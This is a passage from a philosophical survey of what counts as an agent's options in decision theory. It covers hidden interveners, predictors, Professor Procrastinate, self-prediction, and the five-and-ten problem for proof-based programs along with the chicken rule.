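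To solve this, he moves ability from the definition of an option to the account of what an agent ought to do. An agent's options are what she is certain she can do, and she ought to do *as much as she can* of the best one. If something would stop her halfway through pulling the best lever, she ought to try to pull it. If she cannot even decide to pull it, there is nothing she ought to do. He argues separately that only decisions should count as options.

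Schwarz at first preferred a rule about control. If a fact is outside the agent's control and she is not certain of it, none of her options should entail it. Suppose raising her hand in a quiz amounts to betting that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. If we described her option as "raising her hand, Caesar having crossed the Rubicon", she could not lose the bet. The rule also excludes fording the creek, because fording it entails that Jane is strong enough. Under this rule, unlike the certainty rule, flying is not an option for someone who falsely believes she can fly.

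In a later post, *What are our options? (again)*, he found a gap in his rule. Bob suspects, correctly, that the button in front of him is a light switch. By pressing it, he makes it true that he presses the button if and only if it is a light switch. That is an absurd way to describe his option, but it entails no single fact outside his control, so the rule allows it. The post also disputes Hedden's reading of Lewis, who required an agent's options to be as detailed as she can make them and to cover every possibility between them. If one of Jane's options settled that she is strong enough to ford the creek, another would have to settle that she is too weak, and she cannot make that true. Fording therefore fails Lewis's definition, but the real problem with the definition is that in many situations nothing satisfies it.

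Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, adds that an agent's options must be detailed enough to distinguish every act she could choose. This requirement causes a problem even if options are decisions. An expert marksman has fine control over thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle. "He decides to shoot at the target" does not distinguish between them, and "he decides to set his joints at these exact torques" does not describe anything he knows he is doing.

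Schwarz's own proposal borrows from how engineers model robots. A robot sends a command to its motors that usually moves it to the left, though not if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. The robot needs only a label for the command, not a description of it, and probabilities, which it can learn, for what will happen given that label. Schwarz suggests modelling people in the same way. Each internal state that can control a person's behaviour has a label. These labels are her options, and they imply nothing about the outside world. When she chooses, she becomes certain only of the label. Jane might have a label that carries a 60% probability of getting across and a 40% probability of drowning, which again comes to −34. Schwarz thinks ordinary descriptions such as "turn left" do little harm for everyday purposes.

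*Options as mentalia*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, treats options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible for herself. On this account, a restaurant she has never heard of is not an option for her, and neither is becoming a doctor if she can imagine it but thinks it impossible for a person like her. This is a plausible description of how people deliberate, which is the abstract's aim. As a basis for advice, it would need something like Mullen's "as much as she can", because otherwise fording the creek would be an option for a hiker who overrates her strength.

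### The hidden intervener

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a case that causes trouble for Hedden's requirements. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones decide on the act and perform it. But Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt used the case to argue that a person can be to blame for an act even if he could not have done otherwise. In later versions a demon or a brain implant often takes Black's place.

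Black leaves Jones's state of mind unchanged, but Jones can no longer decide against the act. Someone with the same beliefs and desires could have decided against it if nobody had been watching. The decisions a person can make therefore seem to depend on more than her state of mind.

Hedden considers a demon who will strike the agent down if she is about to make the decision that looks best to her. She cannot make that decision, so it is not true that she ought to. It is also not true that she ought to make a worse one. He concludes that there is nothing she ought to do, and that the demands of rationality apply only to people whom no demon is obstructing. He thinks those people's options still depend only on their states of mind.

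Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies with a case in which the intervener is kind. A man can decide to invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would redirect his brain if he were about to decide on the woodchipper, but does not care about his finances. He buys lottery tickets, and the angel does nothing. Surely he ought to have invested the money, and it is fair to criticise him for wasting it. So rationality still makes demands on him, even though the angel, who is outside his mind, has removed one of his options. Mullen makes the same objection and adds that a person may wrongly suspect that somebody is watching her, and so be unsure which decisions she can make.

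Koon reports that Hedden later narrowed his reply, so that rational norms fail to apply only when the intervener blocks the option that looks best. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who would block the decision to invest. The man would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets. This seems right, but Koon admits that if the man buys the tickets while wrongly believing that he could have invested, he has done the best he could and so escapes a criticism he seems to deserve.

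### An argument that nobody has any options

Angels and imps remove one option at a time, but Koon also argues that the ability and state-of-mind requirements together remove every option. This argument does not use the belief requirement, which Hedden has since given up, and it holds even if "state of mind" covers everything in the agent's mind.

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same state of mind who will cease to exist an instant later, perhaps because a bus that she has not seen is about to hit her.
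2. This duplicate cannot carry out any option, because even making a decision takes some time.
3. By the ability requirement, the duplicate has no options.
4. By the state-of-mind requirement, the agent has no option that her duplicate lacks.
5. So the agent has no options either.

A Frankfurt device yields a smaller version of the argument. For any decision, there could be a duplicate of the agent with a device that would block it, so, by the state-of-mind requirement, the decision is not an option for anyone. In both versions, the duplicate only has to be possible. The only exceptions are godlike beings whose actions take no time.

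Koon keeps the ability requirement, because a theory without it would require agents to do the impossible, but rejects the state-of-mind requirement, which leaves little reason to restrict options to decisions. Koon suggests that each of an agent's options is a complete combination of small movements, over the next short interval, of every muscle and mental faculty she consciously controls. Jane's options would be ways of moving her legs, and fording the creek would be far too large an action to count as an option. She could still be wrong about what her options are. Koon thinks this is unavoidable on any account that ties options to abilities, and that people know which simple movements they can make at least as well as they know what they can decide.

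Hedden has accepted elsewhere that an ideally rational agent would need no time to decide, and that humans fall short of this ideal. Koon answers that the argument shows that people have no options at all, rather than that they are imperfectly rational. There would then be nothing to assess for rationality.

Hedden might do better here to rely on his original restriction. He could say that the dying duplicate, like the demon's victim, is not subject to rational demands, and that the state-of-mind requirement applies only when comparing agents who are. That would block step 4. But it would not help with the guardian angel case, because the angel leaves the man subject to rational criticism but with one fewer option than his unwatched duplicate.

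Mullen's theory offers another solution by denying step 3. The duplicate has the same options as anyone else who is certain of the same things, but she can't do any part of the best one, so there is nothing she ought to do. This also answers Koon's worry about impossible demands, because the advice never goes beyond what the agent can do. The drawback is that some of an agent's "options" may be things she is unable to do.

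Schwarz agrees that the mere possibility of a demon refutes Hedden's claim about decisions, but prefers to set such cases aside. He imagines a demon who makes an agent decide to turn left whenever she is about to decide to turn right, and vice versa. If she has good reason to turn left, we should predict that she will decide to turn right. Schwarz keeps the principle that rational agents choose the best option by restricting decision theory to agents who can make every decision they are considering.

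He concedes that this leaves out people who merely suspect a demon. Suppose a woman thinks a demon may kill her just before she decides to turn left. If she decides to turn left, no demon has stopped her, so the probability that the demon kills her, given that decision, is zero. The danger disappears from her calculation, just as drowning disappeared from Jane's. Mullen proposes that in such cases her option is the conditional that if she were able to decide to turn left, she would. She can make this true without being certain that she is able to decide, and her calculation still includes the demon, but a conditional is a strange thing to choose.

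### Interveners and predictors

Like Newcomb's predictor, Black forecasts what a person will decide. But the predictor uses her forecast only to choose what to put in box B, while Black is ready to use his to intervene on Jones himself.

A player whom the predictor expects to take both boxes is still able to take only box B. Now suppose that Black is also in the room and wants her to take both. If she were inclined to take only box B, he would step in and make her take both. If she takes both of her own accord, the situation looks the same from outside as it would without Black, because the predictor has already acted and Black doesn't intervene. But taking only box B is an option for the player only if Black is absent.

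The difference is easy to miss when the predictor never errs. A predictor can be infallible in at least two ways. She may only forecast, as in the usual problem, but understand people so well that her forecasts match whatever they go on to choose. Or she may force people to do what she forecast. In that case the player is unable to do anything else, and it would be pointless to advise the player to take one box after a forecast of two.

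Schwarz draws a similar line between falling out of a helicopter and reaching a junction on a hike. Nothing the falling person believes or wants will affect where she goes. At the junction, whether the hiker turns left or right depends on her beliefs and desires, and this is all the control that decision theory needs. The theory still applies if someone could predict which way she will go, or if determinism is true. He points out that researchers in artificial intelligence apply decision theory to agents whose behaviour they take to be predictable from their design and inputs.

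### What she would do if she chose to

These comparisons rely on a test of ability that philosophers call the conditional analysis. A person can do something just when she would do it if she chose to. Ruth fails the test because her door is locked, and Clara passes it.

The test is less clear about skills. J. L. Austin described a good golfer who tries to sink a putt and misses. Taken strictly, the test implies he could not have sunk it, since he chose to sink it and failed. Some philosophers accept this, while others say he was able to because he would usually succeed in similar circumstances. Mullen leaves the matter open, since either notion of ability works for a theory of options.

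A more damaging objection comes from phobias. Suppose a strong swimmer with a severe phobia of water is standing on a riverbank while a child drowns. If she chose to jump in, she would reach the child, so according to the conditional test she is able to save him. But her phobia prevents her from choosing to jump. A person can pass the test and still be unable to act, because the test depends only on what would happen if she made the choice, not on whether she can make it.

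The conditional analysis of ability also fails when there is a hidden intervener. If Jones had decided against the act, he might well have refrained from it, but Black would have stopped him from deciding that. One could add that the agent must also be able to choose the act. But then the ability to choose needs an explanation, and it does not help to say that the hiker would choose to jump if she chose to choose it.

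Schwarz avoids the conditional analysis partly because of its known problems. His account starts one step before the decision, with the agent's beliefs and desires. A decision is available to her if some possible variation in them would lead to it, and she can do whatever some available decision would bring about. He notes that this is still vague. For example, it is unclear whether wanting to touch the spider on the wall is a possible variation in the desires of someone with severe arachnophobia.

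The answer probably depends on how the phobia works. Some people with phobias want very much to do the thing they fear, and have every reason to do it, but still cannot decide to. The swimmer may be desperate to save the child, but if no change in what she wants would enable her to decide to jump, she is unable to choose. If she would jump for her own child but not for a stranger's, she can decide to jump and is only very reluctant.

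Strong aversions are harder to classify. Mullen suggests that a person may find torturing kittens so abhorrent that she is unable to decide to do it. One could equally say that she could do it if she were inclined to, but that she never will be. Still, not every firm attachment is an inability. Clara is as certain to stay with her child as most people are to leave kittens alone, but her decision, unlike the swimmer's, still responds to reasons, since she would go at once if a doctor sent her downstairs for medicine.

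### Four grades

People who reliably fail to do something can therefore be in four quite different positions.

| Grade | Example | What would happen if she wanted to do it | Can she decide to? | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically unable | Ruth behind the locked door | She would decide to, try, and fail | Yes | No |
| Would be blocked | A player whom Black is watching | Black would stop her before she decided | No | No |
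| Cannot bring herself to decide | The swimmer with a phobia of water | She would still not decide to | No | No |
| Able but certain not to | Clara, or a player whom a perfect predictor expects to take both boxes | She would decide to and do it | Yes | Yes |

Correct forecasts alone don't show whether a person is unable to act or only reluctant, but an adviser needs to know. Telling the swimmer to jump is useless because she is unable to, but the same advice could save the child if she were only reluctant.

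On Bratman's view, a person's own forecast can move her from one grade to another. A smoker who becomes convinced that she would never carry out a decision to quit can no longer make that decision. Somebody else's forecast does not have this effect. If her doctor came to the same conclusion and kept it to himself, she would be as able to decide as before.

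## Professor Procrastinate and agents who forecast their own choices

People often forecast their own choices and act on the forecast, which makes them both agent and predictor. For example, someone who puts her alarm clock across the room expects that she would otherwise switch it off and go back to sleep.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith described the original case in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) made it famous. An editor invites Procrastinate to review a book. Procrastinate is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing would prevent him from doing so. If he declines, the editor will find a less suitable reviewer who will write the review.

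| What Procrastinate does | Value (for illustration) |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and does not write | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that he would write the review if he accepted. Accepting is then worth 10*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*, and declining is worth 5, so accepting is better only if *p* exceeds one half. If his record suggests that *p* is one in five, accepting is worth 2 and he should decline. The threshold is higher if breaking the promise does damage. If accepting and not writing were worth −10, accepting would be worth 20*p* − 10, and *p* would have to exceed three quarters.

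### Actualism, possibilism and securitism

This calculation treats Procrastinate's later conduct as a fact to forecast, like the weather. Philosophers disagree about whether he may treat his own conduct that way.

Actualists think he ought to decline, because what he ought to do depends on what would actually happen if he did it, and if he accepted, he wouldn't write the review. Possibilists think he ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over the rest of his life. He can accept and write the review, so they think he ought to accept, even though he wouldn't write it.

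The two sides can agree about his abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes two senses of ability, both from Smith. In the first, he can write the review if he can take the first step now, will then be able to take the next, and so on to the end. In the second, he can write it only if wanting now to write it later would result in his writing it. If no resolution he makes today would last until the book arrives, he has the ability only in the first sense.

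This complicates the test that separated Ruth from Clara, which is whether an agent would do something if she were inclined to. Clara would leave the ward within minutes of wanting to, so it hardly matters when she has the inclination. The timing matters a great deal for Procrastinate, who would write the review if he wanted to when the book was on his desk, but not if he wanted to only today. When the time comes, writing will be an option that he reliably does not choose, but today he is more like someone who has to depend on an unreliable colleague.

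Portmore, in *What Are Our Options?*, counts as an agent's options at a time only what is "scrupulously securable" by her then. Roughly, these are the things she can make sure of through the intentions she forms now. This view, known as securitism, agrees with actualism in some versions of the case and with possibilism in others. Suppose that Procrastinate would not in fact write the review if he accepted:

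| | A firm resolution today would last, but he would not make one | No resolution today would last |
|---|---|---|
| Actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Securitism | Accept, and resolve to write | Decline |

Possibilism can recommend a choice that leads to disaster. In one version of the case in the encyclopedia, a graduate student asks Procrastinate for comments on a paper, and will kill himself if Procrastinate agrees and then does nothing. Possibilism still requires Procrastinate to agree. Possibilists reply that he also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he will not do the work. They say something similar about a friend who rightly advises him to decline. Fred Feldman points out that if a child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and he ought to turn right, we should tell him to turn left. Good advice can therefore be false.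 This may explain what the friend should say, but it is less useful to Procrastinate, who cannot guide himself with advice he believes to be false.

Actualism has a problem with consistency. Jackson and Pargetter distinguish how to evaluate options from which set of options to consider, and in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) they write that the right set depends on what one wants to know. Procrastinate ought to decline if we compare accepting with declining, but he ought to accept and write if we compare accepting and writing with everything else he could do. He cannot do both, yet Jackson and Pargetter insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything he ought to do.

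Their answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that his obligations would change if he did better. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be false that he would not write if he accepted, so he would have had no obligation to decline. The answer is consistent, but as things stand the theory still implies two obligations that he cannot fulfil together. Smith and Jordan Howard Sobel designed their versions of actualism to avoid this conflict.

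### When a vice becomes an excuse

Critics also complain that actualism lets people off too easily. A diligent colleague who received the same invitation would have to accept it and spend weeks on the review. Procrastinate is permitted to decline because he is lazy, and if he became lazier he would have even fewer duties. Securitism partly answers this complaint because it does not excuse someone who could ensure that he writes the review by making a firm resolution today. But it does excuse someone whose laziness would outlast any resolution, even though his vice seems worse.

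One reply is that a person may be right to plan around a fault and still be to blame for having it. This reply doesn't settle how he may use the fault in his reasoning. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, discusses two cases from Stephen White. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets, and a friend has just told him an embarrassing one. In the first case, Pierre reasons that he will give it away sooner or later, so he may as well do it now and impress the popular crowd. In the second, he expects that if he doesn't tell it now, he will blurt it out later, when it would do far more damage, so he tells it now, when it will do little.

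Both Pierres act on the same forecast, but only the first seems to be using his weakness as an excuse. White would rule out reasoning that lets a person use her own expected wrongdoing to gain benefits she would have to give up if she were more virtuous. Hieronymi instead says that in choosing a second-best plan, Pierre should still be guided by the reasons he would want to act on if he could rely on himself. That allows him to betray his friend in order to limit the damage to the friend, but not in order to impress the crowd.

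The same constraint applies to Procrastinate. He may decline because the editor needs a review, but he may not use his laziness as a pretext for a free summer. Hieronymi thinks he should first look for a way to make himself write, such as a side bet that raises the stakes. Suppose the bet would raise his chance of writing from 20% to 80%, and he would lose 3 if he failed. Accepting would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, which is better than declining. If no such method is available, she thinks he should decline. Accepting and merely resolving harder to write would be irresponsible, because other people would bear the risk.

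### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

So far, Procrastinate has been forecasting whether he will write the review later. Can he also forecast the choice he is making now, for instance by thinking it 70% likely that he will decline while he is still deciding whether to?

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that such a probability has any place in his deliberation. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. He allows an agent to forecast her future choices as she would anybody else's. But for the choice she is making now, he holds that she must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, so she cannot be certain she will reject it, and that she should not assign her options any probabilities.

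Levi (2007) bases his argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* on betting. A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to ask what she would pay for a bet on it. If 70 cents is her fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, her probability for rain is 70%. Suppose accepting is worth 2 to Procrastinate and declining is worth 5, and someone offers him a bet that costs 0.99 and pays 1 if he declines.

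| | Buys the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the invitation | 5 + 1 − 0.99 = 5.01 | 5 |
| Accepts the invitation | 2 − 0.99 = 1.01 | 2 |

At any price below 1, he does best if he buys the bet and declines. His fair price is therefore 1, and if probabilities are betting prices, he must be certain that he will decline. But by Levi's first claim, an act that he is certain not to do is not an option. Declining is then the best option only because it is the only one, so decision theory cannot help him choose. To avoid this result, Levi concludes that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between.

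Spohn argues that the odds do not matter to someone betting on his own act. Suppose Procrastinate can bet that he will accept, and he must gain more than 3 from the bet for accepting to be worthwhile. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, he would gain 5, so he would buy it and accept. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers the same odds, but he would gain only 2, so he would refuse it. No single betting rate describes his behaviour, so there is no rate to identify with his probability of accepting.

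In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that Procrastinate would choose the package of buying the bet and declining. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he will not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, Procrastinate might refuse the bet if he doubted that he would then decline. Levi answers that Procrastinate controls both parts of the package, so he cannot have this doubt while deliberating.

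A more basic objection, which Rabinowicz also makes, is that betting prices are a poor measure of probability when the bet affects the event. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. The price he would pay for that bet does not show how confident he was before anyone offered it. A bet on one's own choice has the same problem, since it adds a reason to make the choice.

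Rabinowicz describes a bet that would avoid the problem. Procrastinate commits himself to a bet on declining, with price *C* and prize *S*, while having no idea whether he will have to buy or sell it. He therefore gains no new motive to accept or decline. If *P* is his probability of declining, buying the bet is worth *PS* − *C* and selling it is worth *C* − *PS*. If he is cautious and judges the commitment by the worse of these values, he will agree only if neither is negative, which requires *P* = *C*/*S*. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare and that nobody could measure probabilities this way in practice. But the example shows that a probability for one's own act can still have some connection with betting.

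Levi objects that these probabilities are useless in deliberation, though he says he never meant that they are incoherent in themselves. Spohn makes the same objection, since an agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz replies that they can at least save time, because there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive act that one is unlikely to choose. These probabilities are also central to Joyce's treatment of Death in Damascus, which starts from the traveller's confidence that she will stay. If Levi is right, she should not have that confidence.

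Joyce accepts that an agent can have probabilities for her current options, but he thinks she has an authority about them that onlookers lack. As Hájek reports it, the evidence of her own will overrides what her past behaviour suggests. A friend who has watched Procrastinate for years may put his chance of declining at 90%, but Procrastinate does not have to defer to that figure when he can decide the matter himself. Liu and Price think this brings Joyce close to Levi, because both views rest on people's special access to their own present states of mind.

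Hájek's reply to the argument about advice is the most relevant to what counts as an option. He denies that certainty makes an act unavailable. Someone who is certain to order red wine can still order white, just as Clara can still walk out of the ward. He adds that a rational person need not be certain that she is rational, and that even if she is certain she will choose rationally, she may still need to work out which choice is rational. These replies seem to defeat the argument, because decision theory can advise against an act that the agent is able to do, even if she is sure she will not do it.

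The thesis would also create gaps in other beliefs. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for his wife's worrying either. Levi accepts large consequences of this kind and uses them against Newcomb's problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to mean that the player is likely to take one box *given* a forecast of one box. To use this reliability in a calculation, she needs a probability for the forecast. If the predictor is 99% reliable in this sense for either forecast, and she thinks a one-box forecast 30% likely, her probability of taking one box must be 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 30.4%. Levi forbids such a probability, so he concludes that this is not a proper decision problem.

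But the problem can instead specify how likely the forecast is to be correct given each choice. EDT needs only those probabilities, which are all the earlier calculations used. Rabinowicz points out that an agent can have probabilities for consequences given her acts without having any for the acts themselves. Levi agrees that a theory built this way is compatible with his thesis.

### Acts of probability zero

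EDT is in more trouble if the agent is certain of her choice and calculates conditional probabilities by the usual formula:

P(write | accept) = P(accept and write) / P(accept)

Suppose Procrastinate thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that he will accept, and one in 5,000 that he will accept and write. The formula gives 0.0002 / 0.001 = 20%, so accepting is worth 2. It would give the same answer if both chances were a million times smaller. But if he becomes certain that he will decline, both chances are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Accepting then has no value that he can compare with the 5 for declining, not even a value of 0.

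If he therefore ignores accepting, as the EDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares would, he will decline even if declining is worth −100.

Hájek would rather treat conditional probabilities as basic than define them by division. This is natural, because Procrastinate can sensibly say "If I accept, there is one chance in five that I'll write it" even if he is sure that he won't accept. But if P(accept) is zero, the division formula doesn't constrain P(write | accept). If Procrastinate puts it at 20%, EDT tells him to decline, and if he puts it at 90%, accepting is worth 9 and EDT tells him to accept. He needs some other basis for this conditional probability. A computer program that can prove what it will do has a related problem with conditionals about the acts it has ruled out.

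Levi separates zero probability from impossibility. In an infinite series of tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the proportion of heads fails to settle at one half is zero, but it could still happen. An option with probability zero could therefore still be open, but the EDT formula would still give it no value. An EDT agent could avoid this problem by never becoming certain what she will choose, since the formula gives a value to any option with positive probability. Most people have good reason to keep some doubt about their own choices, but it would be odd if a rational choice depended on that doubt.

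### Certain but not impervious

Hieronymi argues that certainty about a decision is no obstacle to making it. She thinks the opposite view confuses certain outcomes with impervious ones, which do not depend on what the agent decides. Suppose a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing the patient does will affect that chance. The outcome is uncertain but impervious, so the patient cannot decide whether it happens and can only plan around it. By contrast, someone may be certain that she will marry her partner while knowing that the marriage depends on her decision, so it would be absurd for her to stop deciding and wait for it to happen.

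Hieronymi uses a thought experiment to show that even a certain forecast does not replace a decision. Neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that it will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but believing it does not make her walk. For her to walk intentionally, they have to make her decide to walk, and she will decide by considering reasons for walking, such as the fresh air. In another version, she pays them to make her decide at 7:30 every morning to take a walk. One cold morning she decides to stay on the sofa, though she is still confident that the chip will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks that she may as well go, and goes.

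These examples support the claim that predicting and deciding are different, and that a person can do both. They give less support to the claim that the alternative is still open. If the scientists would override any contrary decision, they are like Black, the hidden intervener. The walk depends on the volunteer's decision, but she cannot decide against it at 7:30.

Hieronymi's example of testimony does not have this drawback. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her very well, is sure that she will, and the woman trusts her friend enough to be sure too. But she has not decided, because she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. Since her certainty comes from her friend, she can have it before she has weighed the reasons herself. This answers the objection that anyone who is certain of her own choice must already have made it.

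Levi would have to say that she cannot decide until she gives up her certainty, or that refusing is not an option while she is certain. Neither seems right, because as she comes to see why she should adopt the child, she has more reason to trust her friend's judgement, and she could still refuse if she found a strong reason against adopting. The example therefore counts against Levi's claim that an agent must regard every option as a serious possibility. But she decides by thinking about the child and the life they would have together, so the example does not show that her certainty helps her to decide. It is compatible with Spohn's view that the probability of an act has no role in choosing it.

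The betting argument does not count against her certainty either. She thinks adoption is best, so by Levi's reasoning she should pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $1 if she adopts, as should someone certain to adopt. But when a person expects to choose badly, the probability the argument prescribes differs from the one he has. Suppose Procrastinate believes that declining is best but is certain that he is about to accept out of vanity. According to the betting argument, his probability for declining should be 1, but it is 0. The argument assumes an agent who does what she thinks best, and he does not expect to. Hieronymi regards this as ordinary weakness of will, in which the reasons a person recognises differ from the ones he acts on, and she does not think being predictable makes it more puzzling.

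EDT still has difficulty with the woman who trusts her friend, because it cannot assign a value to refusing if she is completely certain that she will adopt. Hieronymi thinks the woman can decide without imagining a future in which she refuses, much as one can conclude that two times two is four without imagining that it is not. That may be true of how people decide, but a theory that ranks options has to give refusing a value. CDT can do this, but EDT needs a conditional probability from another source, because her friend has told her only what she will do, not what would follow if she refused.

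## The five-and-ten problem: a program that proves what it will do

The woman who trusts her friend has good evidence about what she will choose. A computer program that can read its own source code might be able to prove what it will choose, as it could prove the result of a sum. Such programs are useful for studying options because anyone can write out a program's reasoning in full and look for the step that goes wrong.

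In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described a simple agent that is a computer program. Its world is a second program, which runs the agent's program and outputs a payoff based on the act it returns. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent has the source code of both. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I take act *a*, the payoff is *u*". It then takes the act with the highest payoff it has proved. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000, so it takes one.

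The program's code determines which act it will return, so returning any other act is logically inconsistent with that code. Slepnev still thought he had found a workable notion of "could" for a deterministic program. On his account, the acts a program could take are the ones it compares by proving conditionals about them.

### How the search goes wrong

Suppose the program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, use this choice to show how a search for proofs can fail. Their program has three instructions:

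1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take $5.
3. Otherwise, take $10.

The program always takes $5 if its search is long enough, even though the design looks safe because the $5 bill is worth less than the $10 bill.

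The problem comes from how the program's logic treats "if". A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true.

| | The program takes $5 | The program takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| "If it takes $5, it gets $5" | true | true |
| "If it takes $10, it gets $0" | true | false |

Let *S* be the statement that joins the two conditionals in the table. If the program finds a proof of *S*, it compares 5 with 0 and takes $5. Both conditionals are then true, but the second is true only because the program does not take $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof spurious.

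It remains to show that a proof of *S* exists, and this follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove that if a particular statement has a proof in the system, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Surprisingly, this means that the system can prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway.

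The argument for taking $5 goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of *S*.
2. The program's search is long enough to find it, so the program takes $5.
3. Both halves of *S* are then true, so *S* is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only elementary logic and the two source codes, so the system can prove that if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *S*.
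6. The program finds this proof and takes $5.

The program has proved nothing false, so checking its work or giving it more time would not help. Slepnev made the same point in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. His agent receives a proof that some act is best and checks that the proof is valid before acting on it. Whoever supplies the proof can still make the agent take the worse act, because Löb's theorem guarantees that there is a valid proof in favor of that act.

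Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is lopsided, since finding a proof can only lead it to take $5. A more balanced program would accept any proof about what the two acts pay and choose the act that pays more. If it tried short proofs first, it would take $10, because it is very easy to prove what each bill pays. But this depends on the world being simple. Slepnev imagines adding a long calculation to the part of the world program that pays out the larger sum. A spurious proof may then well be shorter than an honest one, because only the honest one has to work through the calculation.

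### An option without a usable value

The program would receive $10 if it returned that act, and no lock or hidden intervener prevents it from doing so. In this respect it resembles Clara, who could leave the ward but will not. It is harder to say what being inclined to take $10 would mean for a program. Its search would have to end differently, and how a deterministic search ends is a mathematical fact. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask which acts a deterministic procedure "could have taken", given that it will select exactly one. They set the question aside, assume they are given a set of acts, and ask how to evaluate them.

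The five-and-ten program has the right set of options, since its instructions mention both bills, but it lacks a usable value for one of them. For an EDT agent, an act that she is certain not to do has no value. For a program that reasons by proof, such an act has too many values. Once the program can prove that it will not take $10, it can prove that if it takes $10, it gets $0. It can also prove the same statement with $10 or a million dollars in place of $0, because any conditional with a false antecedent is true.

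The rejected act can therefore also look too good. Soares and Fallenstein imagine one program that always returns Low and a second that must find the best output for the first. The options are High, Medium and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. The second program can prove that the first never returns Medium. It can then prove that if the first returned Medium, the outcome would be worth 3, so it may recommend Medium over High.

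Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent. It seems not to, since changing the payoffs could not change the word. The rock cannot choose High. A program that compares payoffs is different, because its choice depends on the comparison. But a proof that the output will not be "High" has the same form for the rock and the program, so the program's method of evaluation does not distinguish an act it is unable to choose from one it reliably does not choose.

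People have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that a person who knows she will take it may make some absurd prediction about taking the $5, such as "I'd have to be blind". This does no harm, because she is right to reject the $5 anyway, whereas the program makes its absurd prediction about taking the $10, the better act. Demski and Garrabrant study the case because they think it shows that nobody has properly explained how an agent works out the consequences of acts it will not perform, not because they expect future machines to fail at this particular choice.

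### Doing whatever one has proved one will not do

One repair is to stop the program from proving what it will do. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev adds a rule that he and Vladimir Nesov devised: if the program proves that it will not take some act, it must take that act immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, and others call it the chicken rule. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.)

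The rule eliminates the spurious proof. The world's code is enough to prove that taking $10 pays $10. If the system could also prove that taking $10 pays $0, it could combine the two results to prove that the program does not take $10. The rule would then make the program take $10, so the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove that taking $10 pays $0. The program compares $10 with $5 and takes $10.

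The rule is never triggered. It works by preventing the program from proving what it will choose, even though the choice is as determined as before.

However, the rule requires the program to know that no proof exists, not just that it has failed to find one. Slepnev therefore gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop running, which no computer can do. His earlier program needed no oracle because it limited the length of proofs, but he came to regard the limit as arbitrary. The rule also depends on the proof system being sound. If the system ever falsely proved that the program would not walk off a roof, the program would walk off the roof.

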